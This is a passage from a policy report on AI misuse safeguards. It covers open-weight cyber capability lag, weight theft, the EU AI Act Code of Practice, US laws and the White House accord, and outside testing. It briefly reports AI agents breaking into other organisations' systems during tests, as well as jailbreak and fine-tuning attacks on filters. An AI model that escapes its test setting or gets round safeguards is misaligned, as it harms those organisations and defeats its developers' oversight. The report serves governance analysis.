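The range in AISI's July figure comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, though AISI had fewer long tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The newsletter Interconnects cautions that CAISI and Epoch AI test models in simple, standard setups rather than in the software that developers train them to use, so the gap in practice may differ.

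GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026. If the six-to-seven-month cyber lag held, an open model as good at hacking would appear around March or April 2027. This date is a guess, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Attackers will wait longer if the leading open-weight developers start withholding dangerous models, as DeepSeek's framework may require.

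A half-year delay is still useful if defenders use the hosted model to find and fix flaws before an open equivalent becomes available. Using the same ability may also cost less by then. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights removes the same safeguards as publishing them, so claims about how well filters and monitoring protect a hosted model hold only if its weights are secure. The developer may not know about the theft, and defenders gain nothing from the stolen copy.

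In the worked example, the developer's limit was 0.05 added successes a year, and the guarded model added 0.032. If the weights leaked at the start of the year and reached the same 20 attackers, that figure would rise to 0.164. About a 14% chance of such a leak would bring the expected total up to the limit, even if every filter worked as planned.

How likely that is depends on who tries to steal the weights. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, distinguishes five tiers of attacker, which Zhang summarises:

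1. Amateurs.
2. A skilled individual with a few weeks and up to $10,000.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations.
5. The most capable of these institutions, in their top-priority operations.

A developer's claim that its weights are secure means little unless the developer specifies which tier of attacker it can stop. Google DeepMind had the third tier in mind when it reasoned that people seeking help with weapons are unlikely to steal weights. But these people could get the weights without stealing them, because a syndicate could sell a copy or an insider with a grievance could post one online.

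Some versions of a model need more protection than the product. A thief who takes a helpful-only model doesn't have to remove any refusals. A worst-case retraining test produces an even more dangerous model, because the developer has deliberately made it better at causing harm. OpenAI did not release the versions of gpt-oss that it retrained this way. A developer that runs such a test should keep as few copies of the retrained model as possible and delete them when it no longer needs them.

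## What the law requires and who checks

NIST's draft guideline is voluntary, and companies write their own safety frameworks, but the European Union's AI Act is binding on developers that offer their models in the EU. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those that are as capable as the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), developers of these models must test them under attack, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from cyber threats. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't remove these duties.

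In July 2025 the EU published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by independent experts, which explains how a developer can meet these duties. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

### What the Code asks of a developer

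Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Fraud is not one of the four, and abusive sexual images are only on a longer list of examples to consider.

For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and justify why its use of these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a safety margin for weak tests, later gains in ability and safeguards that people get around. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code does not define how much risk is acceptable, so two companies could reach different decisions about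 equally dangerous models and both claim to have followed it.

Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how the developer will release the model. A developer who releases open weights therefore has to consider that users might retrain the model, and can't rely on filters that users can leave out.

The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it. Testers must be as good at getting dangerous help out of the model as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer then writes a report comparing the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities.

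The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is too few to check the grading. If an automated judge misses a quarter of successful attacks, five randomly chosen successful attacks would all be graded correctly about 24% of the time. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for more samples.

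The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can do so up to 15 business days later if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and receives an interim report first. The Code doesn't require the developer to wait for the Office's approval before releasing the model. The developer generally has to update the report for its most capable models every six months, or sooner if something undermines its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

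The Code also requires developers to protect their models' weights from theft by insiders and by outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A developer is exempt from this requirement if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption rests on the marginal-risk argument, which is most convincing in this case.

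After a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Harm in which the model was involved | First report due after the developer learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

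The developer sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, which describes any safeguards that failed. The first report could be due halfway through an investigation like the ten-day one into the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, so the Code of Practice lets developers leave gaps and fill them in later. A developer that monitors its model poorly may never learn of an incident and so never have to report it. There doesn't seem to be a deadline for reporting a jailbreak that harms nobody, though the developer may have to update the model's report.

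### Who has signed and what the Commission has done

The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48. xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed in July 2025 to sign only the chapter on safety and security. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign EU's AI code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign because it considered the Code legally unclear and its obligations too broad. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

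The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

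The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, in two sets described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

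In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the European Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) noted that the Commission had not yet penalised either company.

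These cases concern models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so they offer little guidance on how the Commission would judge a weak filter against misuse. The Act also may not fully cover these tests, because it partly exempts research done before a model goes on sale.

AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Code is more permissive and allows a developer to release a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra on that basis.

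### The ban on abusive images

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose and, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), services that lack sufficient protections against it. The second category matters most for general-purpose models, because a company can break the law by leaving out safeguards even if it never intended its image generator to make such images.

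UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that providers of image and video tools must introduce content filters, detection of banned material, request blocking and a way to review abuse reports. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines on applying the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before they had final guidance on what counts as enough protection.

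Enforcement was weak at first. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that a German think tank found nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators they need to enforce the Act. The ban will probably affect large companies more than people who run a modified open-weight model on their own computers, because regulators cannot see what those people make.

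### State laws and the White House accord

California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Stelling and colleagues explain that large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which largely follows California's approach, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

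The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models for dangers including cyber, biological and chemical threats; an internal team that checks the monitoring; an outside auditor; and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

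NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any agreed standards to check.

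The government's covert test of four chatbots, published in November, has increased pressure for a federal law. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, will chair the Senate committee on homeland security. MeriTalk reports that she has promised to devote one of its first hearings in the new Congress to AI risks. According to IBTimes UK, she wants stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports of illegal activity to the police. Her party won both chambers in November, but Trump has resisted new safety rules and could veto a bill.

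| Regime | Does it demand safeguards? | Does it demand evidence that they work? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, following the Code | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, including tests under attack. The AI Office gets the full results and the public at most a summary | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU ban on abusive images | Yes | Protections must be sufficient, but final guidance is still missing | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
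| California's SB 53 | Mainly those the company promises in its own framework | Mainly a published plan, which the company must then follow | $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Yes, as a voluntary commitment | An outside auditor assesses the controls, but the accord sets no standard | None |

### How outsiders score the companies' plans

Both the Code and California's law rely on frameworks that companies write themselves, so their effect depends partly on how specific those frameworks are. In the most detailed check, a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting passage, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company or critic can challenge any individual score.

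The median overall score was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had committed to on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
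| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows that a company could score three times the median by copying promises its competitors have already made, which weakens the excuse that the field is too young for better commitments. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow established practices from other industries, but seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Analysing risk seems to be harder, since a company that copied the best practices would still score only 39%.

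The scores cover only written commitments and depend on the researchers' judgement, so an overall score of 18% does not mean that a company has 18% of the safeguards it needs. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the risk-management framework behind the criteria, so someone with different priorities might weight the criteria differently. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the rankings are less useful than the common gaps.

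The study also shows that California's law could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. A company that promises to pause development at a specific threshold risks a fine if it breaks that promise, while one that writes that it "may consider" pausing can hardly violate its commitment. The Code reduces this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain.

### How much access testers get

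An outside tester with an ordinary account can prove that a safeguard fails, as the US government's investigators did. Measuring how much the safeguards reduce the risk is much harder for such a tester, because it requires comparison with a helpful-only model. The tester also can't easily tell whether the classifier missed a request or wasn't running.

The Code requires signatories to have independent evaluators test a model before release, and to give them adequate time, information and access. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define independent evaluators as having no financial dependence on the developer. A testing firm that gets most of its income from one AI company would probably not qualify.

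A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

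Signatories also have to give some independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with few safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These terms are far more open than the confidentiality agreements in the companies' biological bounty programmes. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and people who join a bounty programme might not count as evaluators under the Code.

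Companies already let some outsiders test their models. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, for example, includes results from Irregular, SecureBio and four private red-teaming companies. But a list of testers is weak evidence unless the company also states how long each tester had, which version they attacked and whether they could publish without permission. The Code requires developers to describe evaluators' access and resources in their reports to the AI Office, so the Office should be able to compare the testing conditions at different companies, even if the public can't.

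### Objections to the rules

The Code depends on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "sufficiently robust". It sets no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attacks by experts, and no maximum success rate for those attacks. A company can call almost any filter sufficient, and the Commission may find it hard to prove otherwise in court.

A fixed number would quickly go out of date and mean different things in different tests. The Code instead expects many measures to be at least state of the art, so the standard should rise as defences improve. If two companies can stop a set of public jailbreaks and a third can't, the Commission has a good argument that the third company's safeguards are insufficient. The Commission could make the standard clearer without setting one number for everyone. It could require each developer to state how long its safeguards should hold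 against a specified kind of attacker, then test that claim.

Companies also check much of their own work. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about evaluation results and computing power.

The Commission is building secure test environments to examine leading models itself, etailment reports. It has also added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. This is a serious start, but the office also enforces rules on copyright and transparency, so for now it will probably have to choose a few claims to verify and rely on the threat of fines for the rest.

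Some developers object to the burden of compliance. *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Google agreed to sign the Code but warned that the Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. The burden could be heaviest for small companies, which have fewer staff to run evaluations and write reports. Defenders of the Code can reply that its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and that smaller companies may submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help.

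One of the Code's exemptions favours established companies. To qualify, a developer must show that its new model is as safe as an earlier one, which requires detailed knowledge of the earlier model, including its weights. A company that has already released several models has this knowledge, but a newcomer usually doesn't unless it can find a suitable open-weight model with enough documentation.

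Signatories must give the AI Office an almost unredacted report, but they publish only a summary, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove details that would weaken their safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information. Removing safeguard details is justified, since an exact description of a filter would help people get around it, but signatories could also use commercial sensitivity to hide an embarrassing result. Confidential review by the AI Office partly solves this problem, but customers, researchers and governments outside the EU have to trust the Office's judgement.

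Developers could publish much more without helping attackers. The US investigators withheld their prompts and methods but disclosed roughly how long they had needed. A company could likewise withhold its methods but publish how long its red team needed, how skilled the testers were and how many harmless requests its filters blocked.
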